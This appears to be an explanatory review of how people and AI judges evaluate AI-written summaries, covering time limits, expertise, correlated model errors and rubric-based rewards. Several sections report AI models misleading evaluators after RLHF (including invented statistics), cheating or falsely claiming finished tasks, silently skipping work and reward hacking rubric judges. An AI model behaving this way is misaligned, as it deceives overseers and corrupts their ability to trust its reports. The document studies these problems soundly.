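Zhang and colleagues repeated the test within single sentences, using two collections in which people had labelled each sentence. They split the sentences into smaller claims, and the mean again matched the human labels better, for all five judges on both collections. They checked 20 suspicious sentences by hand and found a real error in nine. In one, the summary said a resolution had passed unanimously, but the source said only that "the ayes have it". In another, the summary said tax collection had risen by 40%, when it had risen from 32% to 40%. The other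 11 suspicions were not confirmed, so mistakes by the judges may explain part of the mean's better match.

Even if the mean clearly matched people's labels better than the strict rule, that wouldn't show that people notice errors and forgive them. Suppose a reader rejects every summary in which they notice a false sentence, but overlooks each false sentence 40% of the time. They would pass 40% of summaries with one false sentence, 16% of those with two, and about 6% of those with three. Their labels would depend on the number of false sentences, much as an averaging reader's would. Reminding people of the rule might help a reader who forgives errors, but it wouldn't help one who never saw them.

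### Time limits

Evaluators often have far less time than they need to read the source. For *QuALITY*, Pang, Parrish and colleagues (2021) wrote multiple-choice questions about passages averaging about 5,000 tokens, or somewhat under 4,000 words. Readers saw a question and its four possible answers, then had 40 seconds to search the passage and five more to choose. On half of the questions, most readers chose a wrong answer.

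The majority answer of three readers with no time limit was right on 93.5% of a sample of questions. On the harder half, the questions that most hurried readers had gotten wrong, it was right on 89.1%. The gap between hurried and unhurried readers is probably wider than it would be for ordinary questions, because the question writers earned a bonus for questions that only unhurried readers could answer.

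Pang and colleagues recruited their readers on Mechanical Turk, where Subbiah and colleagues later found workers who approved nearly everything. But Pang's team first gave applicants a qualifying task, then paid a bonus for accuracy and dropped people whose results fell too low. Untimed readers typically spent 50 to 60 minutes on a passage and its 20 questions. Crowdworkers can evidently read a long text carefully if the job is designed to encourage it.

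*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) used the same passages to study how people evaluate AI answers. RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback. A model received a question with two possible answers, chose one and argued for it. The 35 evaluators were native English speakers, mostly teachers, writers, editors or students. They could see the passage and had three minutes to decide which answer was right, but reading the whole passage at 240 words a minute would take about 16 minutes.

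In a second task, ten students with experience in Python had ten minutes to decide whether an AI-written program was correct. They could write and run their own tests. Evaluators in both tasks earned more for correct verdicts.

Wen and colleagues compared models' outputs before and after training on a stand-in for human approval. For the reading task, they tried two reward models, which predict how people would judge an output. One had learned from people's verdicts on similar arguments, and the other from general preferences on Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare chatbots' answers. For the programming task, the reward depended on passing the two easiest tests, because people in a pilot study had written only two or three simple tests per program.

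| Task and reward | Wrong outputs accepted before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, verdicts on similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Training the model made evaluators approve 6 to 14 percentage points more of its outputs, but the share of correct outputs barely changed. In one case, the trained model invented economic statistics to support a wrong answer, and an evaluator cited them as a reason to agree. The trained model's wrong programs were harder to read, and some passed every test the evaluators wrote, whereas wrong programs from before training typically failed the first test.

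The evaluators didn't put in less effort after the model was trained. In the reading task they used the full three minutes both before and after training, and they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs.

Even in the results from before training, evaluators with the passage in front of them accepted more than 40% of the wrong answers, compared with the 50% they would have accepted by tossing a coin. Wen and colleagues didn't try longer time limits, so their experiment can't show how many of these errors were due to haste.

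### Bugs in the training

The rise in false acceptance after training is now disputed. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) set out to build on the experiment and found what they consider major bugs in its code (*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*).

In the reading task, the code cut each story off after a few hundred tokens before giving it to the model in training. GPT-4o compared the full and shortened stories and judged that the cuts had made about 86% to 88% of the questions impossible to answer. The reward models weren't given the stories, so they had no way to check which answers were right and could reward arguments only for sounding right. When Chandna and colleagues reran the original training, the model ended up choosing the same letter, A or B, about 98% of the time.

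The critics then corrected the version that used general preferences. They gave the full story to both the model and the reward model, replaced Llama 2 with the newer Llama 3.1, and had the model reason before answering. Its accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original experiment it had stayed at around 50%. A model that learns to answer correctly depends less on persuasive wrong answers for reward, and the critics found no sign that this one was exploiting the reward model.

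The failed replication also has gaps. When Chandna and colleagues restored the shortened stories but kept their other changes, the model learned little, yet its accuracy no longer fell as its reward rose. So the missing text can't fully explain the original result, and the newer model or the added reasoning may also have mattered. They didn't correct the other version of the reading task, or the programming task, in which the code had cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions. They also didn't repeat the part with human evaluators.

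Wen and colleagues told the critics that they had limited the information intentionally, because real evaluators can't read everything either. Their paper hadn't mentioned this, though, and had presented the training as standard practice.

Chandna and colleagues accept the general claim that training on human approval gives a model an incentive to mislead people. They say this has already happened in deployed systems trained on users' feedback. But they object that this experiment is poor evidence of how often it happens in ordinary training, and they think the bugs probably inflated the effect.

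The bugs affected how the models learned to write, not how people judged the results, so it is still true that evaluators with the passage and three minutes accepted between 41% and 70% of the wrong answers they saw. But the experiment can't establish that normal training would raise the rate like this.

### Conditions that reduce missed errors

The studies that got better results mostly gave evaluators smaller units to judge, more time, or evidence to weigh, though the support for each is uneven.

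Evaluators agree more closely when they judge a summary in smaller units. In *LONGEVAL*, Krishna, Bransom and colleagues (2023) had experienced freelancers judge long summaries of science fiction stories clause by clause. A summary's score was the share of its clauses that the freelancer judged faithful. The typical spread between evaluators on a 100-point scale was 6.8 points with this method, compared with 18.5 when the same summaries were rated as a whole. For summaries of biomedical articles, the spread was 7.3 points clause by clause and 11.8 for whole summaries.

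But evaluators who agree more don't necessarily miss less. In the story experiment by Subbiah and colleagues, Upwork freelancers passed about 64% of the summaries whether they labelled whole summaries or single sentences. The more certain benefit of small units is that evaluators don't have to combine many impressions into one verdict. A program can apply the strict rule to the separate labels, so evaluators can average only within a unit.

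Smaller units also don't remove the need to read the source. In a test with 50 planted errors, such as a wrong name or an added "not", Krishna and colleagues found that freelancers judged 93% of clauses correctly. Highlighting the relevant passages didn't raise this figure. Most freelancers said afterwards that the highlights weren't enough and they had needed to read the whole document. They spent about two minutes on each clause at first and much less as they got to know the story.

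The evidence that more time helps is stronger, because Pang and colleagues gave hurried and unhurried readers the same questions. In a newer experiment, *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints* (2026), participants were also better at judging the relevance, trustworthiness and stance of what they read when they had enough time.

Time and expertise may still not be enough when the evidence is scattered over many documents. In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) asked PhD-level specialists to check research reports that AI agents had written on questions in the specialists' fields. The reports contained 143 hidden test claims, 120 of them false. The specialists judged only 87 of the 143 (60.8%) correctly. At most 23 of their 56 errors could have been on true claims, so they accepted at least 33 false ones.

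The researchers then had an AI agent check the same claims. Whenever it disagreed with a specialist, it had to present its evidence, and the specialist decided whose case was stronger. After three rounds with increasingly capable agents, the specialists' verdicts were right on 130 of the 143 claims, or 90.9%. In the first round, the agent's evidence led the specialists to correct 32 mistakes, but also to change four correct verdicts to wrong ones.

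Requiring evidence can't account for all of this improvement, because the specialists also got a second look and help from an AI. The three rounds of extra checking together took about half as much of the specialists' time as their first attempt, since they had to reconsider only the disputed claims.

Evaluators could also be required to give evidence for the claims they accept. The freelancers who checked stories sentence by sentence had to explain only the errors they marked, so approving a sentence was less work than rejecting it. If they had to quote a supporting passage for every sentence they approved, they couldn't pass one without looking for its source. None of these experiments tested that rule on its own. The hotel study suggests that hurried workers may reject a true claim when they can't find the supporting passage.

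## Judging work outside the evaluator's expertise

An evaluator can read the whole source and still accept a bad summary because they don't know the field. They can check that a figure matches the source, but they may not know whether it is the right figure to report.

### What an expert notices

Suppose a doctor asks an AI model to summarise a trial of a new drug for preventing migraines. In this invented trial, 300 patients took the drug and 300 took a placebo. The summary reads: "Patients who took the drug had 4.1 fewer migraine days a month. The benefit was similar at all ages. No patient suffered serious liver damage, so the drug is safe for the liver."

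A careful layperson could look up each sentence of the summary in the trial report, which has a table with the 4.1 days, another with similar results for every age group, and a statement that nobody suffered serious liver damage. The layperson would probably approve the summary.

A headache specialist would want to know what happened to the placebo group, whose migraine days fell by 2.9. People often join a trial when their headaches are unusually frequent, so many of them improve whatever they take. The result that matters is therefore the 1.2-day difference between the groups.

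The specialist would also notice that the trial excluded anyone who had already tried two other preventive drugs without success. The report lists this among 14 exclusions, and a layperson has no reason to pick it out. But if most of the doctor's patients are in that group, the trial doesn't show that the new drug will help them.

The claim about the liver seems to restate the report, but the trial was too small to support it. If the drug seriously damaged the liver of one patient in 1,000, there would still be about a 74% chance (0.999^300) of seeing no cases among 300 patients.

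Real AI summaries contain similar faults. In *Ten Headache Specialists versus Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Literature Summarization* (Lozano, Ihara and colleagues, 2026), a specialist complained that some summaries gave clinically irrelevant doses of two migraine drugs, such as 120 mg of atogepant and 30 mg of eptinezumab. Trials often test doses that doctors never go on to use. Someone who compared such a summary with the trial would find the dose there and mark it correct.

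### Ten specialists and 40 summaries

Lozano and colleagues recruited ten headache specialists in the US and Canada, with an average of 21.9 years of medical experience. Each wrote a 200- to 300-word summary answering one clinical question, such as which treatments exist for cluster headache. Three AI models (Anthropic's Sonnet, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Meta's Llama 3.1) answered the same ten questions using abstracts from PubMed, a database of medical research.

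Each specialist then judged the four summaries for each of five questions other than their own, without knowing who or what had written them. For correctness, completeness and conciseness, they started at 10 and took off a point for each flaw. They also rated how useful each summary was. This produced 200 evaluations, five for each of the 40 summaries.

| Author | Correctness | Completeness | Conciseness | Usefulness |
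|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialists | 9.14 | 8.86 | 9.52 | 8.14 |
| Sonnet | 9.12 | 8.40 | 9.52 | 7.34 |
| GPT-4o | 8.16 | 8.26 | 8.76 | 6.60 |
| Llama 3.1 | 8.56 | 7.86 | 8.48 | 6.12 |

The specialists' summaries scored significantly higher than GPT-4o's on all four measures. None of the differences between the specialists' summaries and Sonnet's was statistically significant, though the difference in usefulness came closest to significance. The study used only ten questions, so it could easily have missed a real difference.

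The specialists preferred the human summary in 26 of 50 comparisons. They also tried to pick out the human summary from each set of four, and succeeded 32 times out of 50 (64%, compared with 25% for guessing). In half of the 18 mistakes, they chose Sonnet's summary. Some took typing errors as a sign of a human author, and some AI summaries were recognisable because they were described in the text as a "systematic review". Since the specialists often recognised a colleague's work, they may have favoured it. At least one did not favour it, and thought GPT-4o's summary might be more useful than the human one because it gave dose ranges.

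The specialists' written comments described faults that the scores mostly did not reflect. Specialists cared about whether a summary cited the most important trials, and whether it interpreted the evidence as a clinician would instead of listing findings. One commented that the AI summaries quoted their sources accurately but sometimes repeated mistakes from poor sources. Checking a summary only against its sources would not catch those mistakes. By the specialists' count, Sonnet's summaries contained less fabricated content than the human ones.

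The evaluations took more than 120 hours in total, or about 36 minutes each, for texts that take about a minute to read. The organisers had told the specialists to expect about five hours' work each, but the average was at least 12.

The AI summaries date from early 2025, so newer models might do better. The comparison was somewhat uneven because the models saw only abstracts, while the specialists could draw on full papers and their own experience. The specialists had no answer key, so the scores reflect what they noticed and valued.

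### Experts and non-experts on the same output

The headache study had no group of laypeople to compare with the specialists. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) makes a related comparison, but its non-experts are AI judges. It compares their verdicts on how well AI answers used sources with the consensus of human experts. One judge had guidance based on the experts' judgements. Two others, which ran on the coding agents Codex and Claude Code, had to work out their own standards.

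The biggest difference was in detecting bad sources. The researchers measured agreement with the experts on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. The judge with expert guidance scored 0.79. Without that guidance, Codex scored 0.30 and Claude scored 0.03. The guided judge also used Claude Code, so the guidance probably explains most of the gap between the two Claude judges. The researchers call the comparison preliminary, and laypeople might do better or worse than the unguided judges.

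In the hotel study's small comparison between people, the company's experts dismissed more than half of the crowdworkers' marks that they reviewed. But expertise doesn't guarantee a good verdict, since the PhD-level specialists made many mistakes when judging research reports in their own fields.

### How a novice can choose an expert

People have always had to rely on experts whose work they can't check. The philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, studied the case of a novice who hears two experts disagree and must decide which one to believe. He lists five kinds of evidence that the novice might use:

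- the arguments the experts give;
- whether other experts agree with them;
- what other experts think of their competence, including their credentials;
- their interests and biases;
- their track records.

People now face the same problem with AI models that give conflicting answers. The philosopher Rico Hauswald calls this the "subject/2-AI" problem, as Bell (2026) reports in *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*. Some philosophers object to any comparison of AI with human experts. Majszak and Sartori (2026), in *AI, Experts, and Epistemic Authority*, reply that the comparison requires only that AI could be a source people have good reason to trust, not that it be an expert.

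### Arguments, credentials and interests

Novices usually can't judge an expert's argument directly, because only an expert can assess many of its statements. Goldman thinks they can sometimes judge it indirectly. If one doctor answers every objection and her opponent answers none, she probably knows more, even if the novice can't follow the details. Quick, smooth replies are a weaker sign, because a skilled debater can produce them without knowing much.

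Smooth replies are even weaker evidence when they come from an AI model. Magnus points out in *On trusting chatbots* (2025) that people who learn to write like a physicist usually learn some physics on the way. Language models can imitate an expert's style without getting the content right, so their style is little evidence that a particular answer is true. A model can also answer almost any objection fluently, which makes the outcome of an argument less informative.

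Magnus goes further and argues that chatbots can't be authorities because they have no model of the world, only of what people write. Magnus based this argument on the chatbots of 2023, and it is hard to reconcile with models that can now prove major theorems. The point about style still holds, because a model can write equally well about subjects it knows and subjects it doesn't.

Novices can still reject an answer based on its content. Magnus asked ChatGPT about the James-Rudner-Douglas thesis, an idea in the philosophy of science. It replied that the thesis was named after William James, Karl Popper and C. I. Lewis. A novice can tell from the thesis's name that Popper and Lewis are wrong. But an answer that passes this kind of test may still be a plausible mistake.

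Credentials work because other experts have tested the person who holds them. For AI models, the closest equivalent is a score on a benchmark or a professional exam. A person who passes a medical exam has usually also spent years with patients, whereas a model's score is mainly evidence of how well it answers the kinds of question in the exam. Benchmarks also tend to leave out work that is hard to grade, which is the work a novice most needs help judging.

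Goldman argues that novices can often extend their trust from proven experts to the people those experts trained. Extending trust from one version of a model to the next is less safe, and Magnus notes that developers can adjust a chatbot even between major updates.

Goldman cites a study of published research on new cancer drugs to show how interests can affect conclusions. Of the studies funded by nonprofits, 38% reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with only 5% of those funded by drug companies. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange, 2025) suggests that AI may have an advantage here because it isn't under the social and economic pressures that affect human experts.

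The companies that develop models have commercial interests, and training on users' approval can teach a model to tell people what they want to hear. Users cannot find out which answers a model's training rewarded as easily as a juror can ask who is paying an expert witness.

### When models agree

An obvious way to check an AI answer is to ask several models. Goldman's analysis explains when this helps. If a guru's followers believe everything the guru believes, they will be wrong whenever the guru is, so the agreement of a thousand followers adds no evidence for what the guru said.

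The same reasoning applies to partial copying. A second opinion adds evidence only if the second adviser is more likely to agree with the first when the first is right than when the first is wrong.

Suppose a tenant asks a model whether a lease clause is enforceable, and thinks the chances are even. The model answers yes for 90% of enforceable clauses and 10% of unenforceable ones, so a yes raises the odds that the clause is enforceable to 9 to 1, a probability of 90%. If a second model is equally accurate and its errors are independent of the first model's, a second yes multiplies the odds by nine again, to 81 to 1, or about 99%. But if the second model repeats the first model's yes 95% of the time when it is right and 80% of the time when it is wrong, the second yes multiplies the odds by only 0.95/0.80, or about 1.2, and the probability rises from 90% to 91%.

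Studies of AI models suggest that their errors are far from independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often pairs of models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. In one set of multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each, wrong answers picked at random would match a third of the time. Models generally matched more often than that, especially if they came from the same company or had the same underlying design. More accurate models also made more similar errors.

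Models from different companies may still make the same mistakes. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of the questions they both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public connection between them. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026), GPT-4.1 and Claude models sometimes gave the same wrong answers with high confidence. That comparison covered only 46 hard science questions, so it is weak evidence of how often this happens.

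*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. If 15 models were each right 80% of the time and their errors were independent, a majority vote would be right more than 99% of the time.

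For 98.4% of the Colombian questions, at least one of the 15 models was right, but a layperson could not tell which one. Disagreement is still a useful warning. If two models give incompatible answers, at least one is wrong, and the question may be worth taking to a lawyer.

### Track records

Goldman thinks a track record may be the novice's best evidence of expertise. Some statements that only an expert can assess today will later become easy for anyone to check. His example is a prediction of a solar eclipse over Santa Fe, New Mexico, on a particular day in 2130, which anyone there that day will be able to check by looking up. Similarly, someone who knows nothing about air conditioning can see whether a repair worked. If a person keeps getting such things right, and lucky guesses are unlikely, the novice can infer that they know the subject.

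Judging by track record suits AI models in one respect, because researchers can test a model on thousands of questions and publish the results. But many AI outputs never become easy to check. Later events don't show whether a summary was right, as they do for a forecast, so experts have to read the sources to build a track record for summaries.

An AI's good answers on one topic may also give a novice little reason to trust it on the next. Magnus found that an early version of ChatGPT could give good answers about inductive risk, or how the consequences of being wrong should affect what scientists accept, but gave poor answers about the closely related James-Rudner-Douglas thesis. A user who knew about inductive risk and tested it only on that would have trusted its answers about the thesis too much.

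Lange explains that if a model has a better record than its user, there is an argument for adopting its answers outright. Suppose a model is right on 90% of yes/no questions, its user is right on 60%, and their errors are independent. They disagree on 42 questions in 100, and the model is right on 36 of those. If the user overrides the model in a random half of the disagreements instead of always adopting its answers, their accuracy falls from 90% to 75%.

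Lange nevertheless rejects automatic deference, partly because AI models may show none of the hesitation or self-doubt that can reveal a human expert's uncertainty. On Lange's view, users should defer by default but hold back in four situations:

- the question is outside the area in which people have tested the AI;
- there are signs of bias or repeated errors;
- an equally reliable authority disagrees;
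- the user has relevant information that the AI probably didn't consider.

The last exception is the easiest for a layperson to apply. A patient may know nothing about pharmacology but remember that a drug made them ill ten years ago. The other exceptions may require some expertise. For example, a layperson might not realise that a model tested on adult medicine is outside its tested area when the patient is a child.

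### Errors that reviewers don't notice

The tests above assume that the adviser's errors are unrelated to the reviewer's weaknesses. Bowkis and colleagues of the UK's AI Security Institute argue that training can make this assumption false. A model trained on human approval learns to avoid the errors that reviewers notice, but the errors they miss go uncorrected.

Suppose 100 of a model's reports each contain one error, and reviewers would catch 80 of them. Training then eliminates 72 of the errors that reviewers would catch and none of the others. The model has improved, since only 28 bad reports remain, but reviewers now catch just eight of them. The false acceptance rate, which is the share of bad reports that reviewers accept, has risen from 20% to 71%, even though reviewers still accept 20 bad reports. Reviewers who judge the model by the number of errors they catch would conclude that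 it had improved tenfold.

Bowkis and colleagues focus mainly on alignment research, which aims to make AI systems act as people intend. They expect AI agents to do more and more of it, and give further reasons why the agents' errors could be hard to spot. Agents may make mistakes that a human colleague wouldn't, and that reviewers might not think to look for. For example, an agent might save a test for hidden misbehaviour as "scheming_test.py", which could reveal to the model that it is being tested. Reviewers may also have less time for each piece of work if agents produce a lot of it.

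Shared errors are a problem here too. Suppose agents write ten papers that all suggest a new AI system is safe. If the papers all depend on the same theory of how AI systems behave, and that theory is wrong, all ten could reach the wrong conclusion. A reader who treated them as independent evidence would be far too confident, even if each paper described its own uncertainty correctly.

This argument describes what could happen, and there is little direct evidence of how often it does. The experiment by Wen and colleagues seemed to show that training made errors harder to catch, but critics found bugs in its training code. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' reports that Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45% of attempts at impossible coding tasks, and that GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished such tasks in 29% of samples. These cases show that the models sometimes cheat or misreport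 their work, but because researchers caught them, they aren't evidence that many errors go unnoticed.

### Work that looks better than it is

Ryan Greenblatt describes a similar problem from his own experience in *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, an April 2026 essay from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. He found that the apparent quality of AI outputs was improving faster than their actual quality, especially on work that is hard to check. Projects often seemed to be going well until he discovered that the AI had achieved much less than it appeared to.

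Greenblatt asked Claude Opus 4.5 to reproduce a published experiment and try some variations. It often skipped substantial parts of the project without saying so in its report. When he asked whether it had followed all the instructions, it typically replied at once that it hadn't. It tended to skip parts that were harder to do and whose absence was harder to notice. He suspects that training on hard-to-check tasks had rewarded work that merely looked complete.

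This is one researcher's account, mostly of Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. His use of them was unusual in that he gave them very difficult tasks and let them work unsupervised for long periods. He thinks this made the problems more common and easier to see. Others told him that OpenAI's Codex oversold its work less but was less capable on loosely specified tasks.

Greenblatt saw about a 70% chance that the problem would be greatly reduced within a year, and about a 45% chance that it would virtually disappear. These forecasts apply to tasks that are as hard for future models as his tasks were for the models he used. But he thought similar behaviour was very likely to persist on the work that is hardest to check, where experts often disagree and a quick human review doesn't help much.

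Anthropic has since released several newer models. In Gray Swan's tests, Claude Opus 5.5 cheated much less often than Claude Opus 5, which fits the hopeful part of the forecast. But these tests count only detected cheating, so they provide little evidence about the work Greenblatt was most worried about.

### When later results expose errors

Undetected errors do less damage if something eventually exposes them. Bowkis and colleagues accept that this happens in most fields. Other researchers try to build on a faulty result and fail, or a product based on it doesn't work. Physics has made great progress this way despite long periods of agreement on false ideas. This works less well in fields such as psychology, where hypotheses are harder to test conclusively.

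Bowkis and colleagues reply that alignment research has no safe way to learn from its most important mistakes. Suppose a company uses AI agents to assess whether its next system is secretly pursuing its own goals. If the assessment is too optimistic, the company may release a dangerous system, and the harm it causes could be the first sign of the error. Researchers can practise on today's models, whose bad behaviour is often easy to catch, but methods that work on these models may fail on more capable ones. Bowkis and colleagues conclude that agents must learn to make these judgements reliably before anyone depends on them.

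Most uses of AI summaries carry much smaller risks, but the feedback can still be poor. If the doctor in the migraine example prescribes the new drug, some patients won't improve. Since some patients don't improve on good drugs either, the doctor may never suspect the summary.

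## Turning expert judgement into written criteria

The ten headache specialists spent more than 120 hours judging 40 short summaries. Few organisations could pay experts to review everything a model writes that closely. A cheaper plan is to have experts write a rubric of what they look for, so that other people or an AI judge can apply the same standards to thousands of outputs.

Rubrics vary in how finely they divide quality. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three levels. A holistic rubric produces one overall grade, and an analytic rubric produces separate grades for qualities such as accuracy and clarity. An atomic rubric consists of statements small enough for the marker to answer each with yes or no.

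### A rubric for one clinical trial

To score an output with an atomic rubric, the marker adds up the weights of the criteria it meets and divides by the total weight. If criterion j has weight wⱼ, and cⱼ is 1 when the output meets it and 0 when it doesn't, then

score = (w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₖcₖ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₖ).

Suppose a specialist writes a rubric for summaries of the invented migraine trial, in which patients had 4.1 fewer migraine days a month on the drug and 2.9 fewer on the placebo. The AI summary gave only the 4.1 days and called the drug safe for the liver. The model then revises the summary, adding the comparison with the placebo and the exclusion it had left out, but keeping the claim about the liver.

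| Criterion | Weight | What the marker needs | First summary | Revised summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Says the drug prevented 1.2 more migraine days a month than the placebo | 5 | The summary | No | Yes |
| Every figure matches the trial report | 4 | The summary and the report | Yes | Yes |
| Says the trial excluded people who had tried two other preventive drugs without success | 3 | The summary | No | Yes |
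| Claims no more about safety than a trial this size can support | 3 | Both texts, plus medical and statistical training | No | No |
| Has fewer than 100 words | 1 | The summary | Yes | Yes |

The first summary scores 5/16, or 31%, and the revised one scores 13/16, or 81%.

A layperson could apply most of this rubric. They don't need to know why the placebo matters, because the specialist has already put the right figure in the criterion. But they would probably get the safety criterion wrong, since the report does say that nobody suffered serious liver damage.

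The specialist could replace that criterion with "Does not call the drug safe for the liver", which anyone can mark. But a summary that called the drug safe for the kidneys on equally thin evidence would then pass. Making a criterion more specific can let non-experts apply it, but it then catches only the errors the expert foresaw.

The specialist also has to read the trial before writing the rubric. For a single summary, checking it directly would be quicker. A rubric is worth the effort when developers use it to grade many outputs, as when they compare models or train one.

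### Rubric scores as rewards

*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used rubric scores as training rewards in medicine and science. An AI judge scored 16 attempts at each question. Rubrics written by human experts were scarce, so AI models wrote most of the rubrics from reference answers.

One question asks how much sodium bicarbonate to give a man with dangerously acidic blood over the first four hours. The usual formula gives 780 milliequivalents, but correcting the acidity too fast is risky, so the rubric's criterion is a recommendation of about 150. A judge can check for that number without knowing why it is right.

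Gunjal and colleagues compared this with training on a judge's direct grade out of 10. The best rubric method improved scores by up to 31% on HealthBench, a benchmark of 5,000 health conversations with rubrics written by doctors, and by up to 7% on a set of hard multiple-choice science questions. These gains are relative, so a 31% gain would raise a score from 20% to about 26%.

The HealthBench gain may overstate the improvement. GPT-4o-mini was the judge in both training and testing, so a model that had only learned what GPT-4o-mini scores highly would do well in both. The smaller gain on the science questions is harder to explain this way because those questions have an answer key.

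In a further test, Gunjal and colleagues trained models on part of HealthBench and tested them on 1,000 other conversations.

| Training reward | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Direct grade without a rubric | 23.9% |
| Grade based on a reference answer | 31.7% |
| AI-written rubric, without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Doctors' rubric | 34.8% |
| AI-written rubric, based on a reference answer | 35.9% |

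The AI-written rubrics did about as well as the doctors' rubrics, but only when the AI had a good answer to work from. The choice of criteria seems to matter more than their exact weights. In another comparison, keeping only the essential criteria lowered the score from 37.2% to 34.9%, but removing the importance labels did not lower it.

Rubrics also help because they give partial credit. Many training methods improve a model by comparing its attempts at the same question, so the model learns nothing when every attempt gets the same score. If a model has a 10% chance of passing a test, eight independent attempts will all fail 43% of the time (0.9⁸). Even then, a rubric can give near misses higher scores than much worse attempts.

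Bansal, Amer and colleagues (2026), in *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains*, applied this idea at the investment company Vanguard. Experts graded about 100 search queries rewritten by a model and explained their grades. The researchers turned the grades and explanations into four weighted criteria. Before training, they compared an AI judge's scores with held-back expert grades.

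The final reward combined the rubric with an automatic measure of the search results. It gave at least two different scores in 44% of groups of attempts, compared with 6.5% for a pass-or-fail reward. Search results improved by up to 6.7%. These figures are for the combined reward, so they don't show how much the experts' criteria contributed.

### Rising scores and worse answers

A model can also learn to raise its rubric score without writing better answers. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained models on medical and science rubrics with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, they also had Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger judge that costs about 20 times as much, grade the same answers to a separate set of questions.

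In the medical run with the largest model, both judges' scores rose at first. Scores from Claude, the stronger judge, peaked at 31% after about 240 steps and then fell, while GPT-4o-mini's kept rising to 72%. In science, Claude's scores fell from about 68% to 46%. Stricter marking alone would explain consistently lower scores from Claude, but not scores that fell while the other judge's rose.

This is partly because some criteria, such as "well-organized", appear in many rubrics. A model that starts every answer with a tidy bulleted list can satisfy that criterion each time, whatever the list contains.

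Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, separated the judge's mistakes from gaps in the rubric. They had a panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 check criteria that the training judge had only just started to pass. With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, all three panel members rejected 39% of these new passes early in the medical run and 65% by the end. With the stronger GPT-OSS-120B, the figure stayed between 15% and 21%.

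Both judges made similar mistakes. They passed answers that met only half of a two-part criterion, gave credit for claims missing from the answer, or accepted a related topic in place of the exact point. In the migraine rubric, for example, a judge might accept "some patients could not take part" as a description of who the trial excluded.

Using the stronger judge didn't fix the gaps in the rubrics. The panel preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of questions when it used the medical rubrics, but preferred the original model's answers on 78.4% when it didn't. On a seven-point scale, training raised completeness by 1.07 points but lowered factual correctness by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

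About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded answers for including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and only 8.6% penalised errors or unwanted content. An expert can list what a good answer should contain, but not every way it could go wrong. As training went on, the answers became longer and contained more false claims. A summary writer who learned to keep adding material would do badly, because much of the job is deciding what to leave out.

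Mahmoud and colleagues did not test whether changing the balance of the criteria would solve the problem. The panel's judges were also all AI models, but AI judges tend to favour long answers, so that bias is unlikely to explain why the panel preferred the original model's shorter ones.

### Capturing how experts reason

AI models generated most of the rubrics in these experiments. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale*, a paper from the company Forum AI, describes a slower method that starts with human experts. Over several hundred hours of interviews, they looked at real AI outputs and explained what they noticed, what they compared it with and what would have changed their verdict.

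Forum AI's staff turned the recurring patterns into written standards, then revised them until outside experts could apply them consistently. Another group of experts used the standards to label a set of AI answers, and a senior expert settled their disagreements. Engineers then adjusted an AI judge to reproduce the labels, keeping the standards fixed so that nobody could improve the judge's results by changing what the experts had meant.

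The company tested the method on AI answers to questions about politics and the news.

| What the judge decides | Agreement between two experts (alpha) | AI judge's match with the final expert labels (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| Type of source, such as scholarly or commercial | 0.83 | 0.81 |
| Whether a government controls the source | 0.69 | 0.97 |
| Whether the answer is politically neutral | 0.72 | 0.86 |
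| Which way an answer leans politically | 0.65 | 0.79 |

A score of 1 is perfect on both measures. Alpha corrects for chance agreement, but F1, which combines false alarms and missed cases, does not. The table therefore doesn't show that the AI judge agreed with the experts more than they agreed with each other. The experts' agreement on political lean fell just short of Forum AI's target of 0.67.

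Besides spotting bad sources, the judges ranked sources by quality. The calibrated judge's ranking had a correlation of 0.76 with the experts', compared with 0.59 for Codex and 0.27 for Claude Code, which had no expert guidance. When they judged the sourcing of whole answers, the calibrated judge's correlation was only 0.37, though Codex and Claude Code did worse, at 0.16 and 0.14. Its scores were off by an average of 12.8 points out of 100, compared with about 28 for the other two.

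Expert guidance clearly helped, but how much is uncertain. The unguided judges had only a brief description of the task and one chance to revise their work, so more detailed instructions might have closed some of the gap. Forum AI also has a commercial interest in the result. It has not yet published results for factual accuracy, the standard closest to faithfulness in a summary.

### Biases of AI judges

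AI judges can also have preferences that are not in the criteria. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) lists several from earlier research, including preferences for long text, answers in a particular position and the judge's own writing.

*Blind to the Human Touch* (Fang, Liu et al., 2026) measured two such biases in summaries. Nine models chose between a human summary and an AI summary of the same article. To limit the effect of length, the researchers used human summaries of about 100 words and asked for AI summaries of the same length. Each model saw each pair in both orders, and a preference counted only if the model chose the same summary both times.

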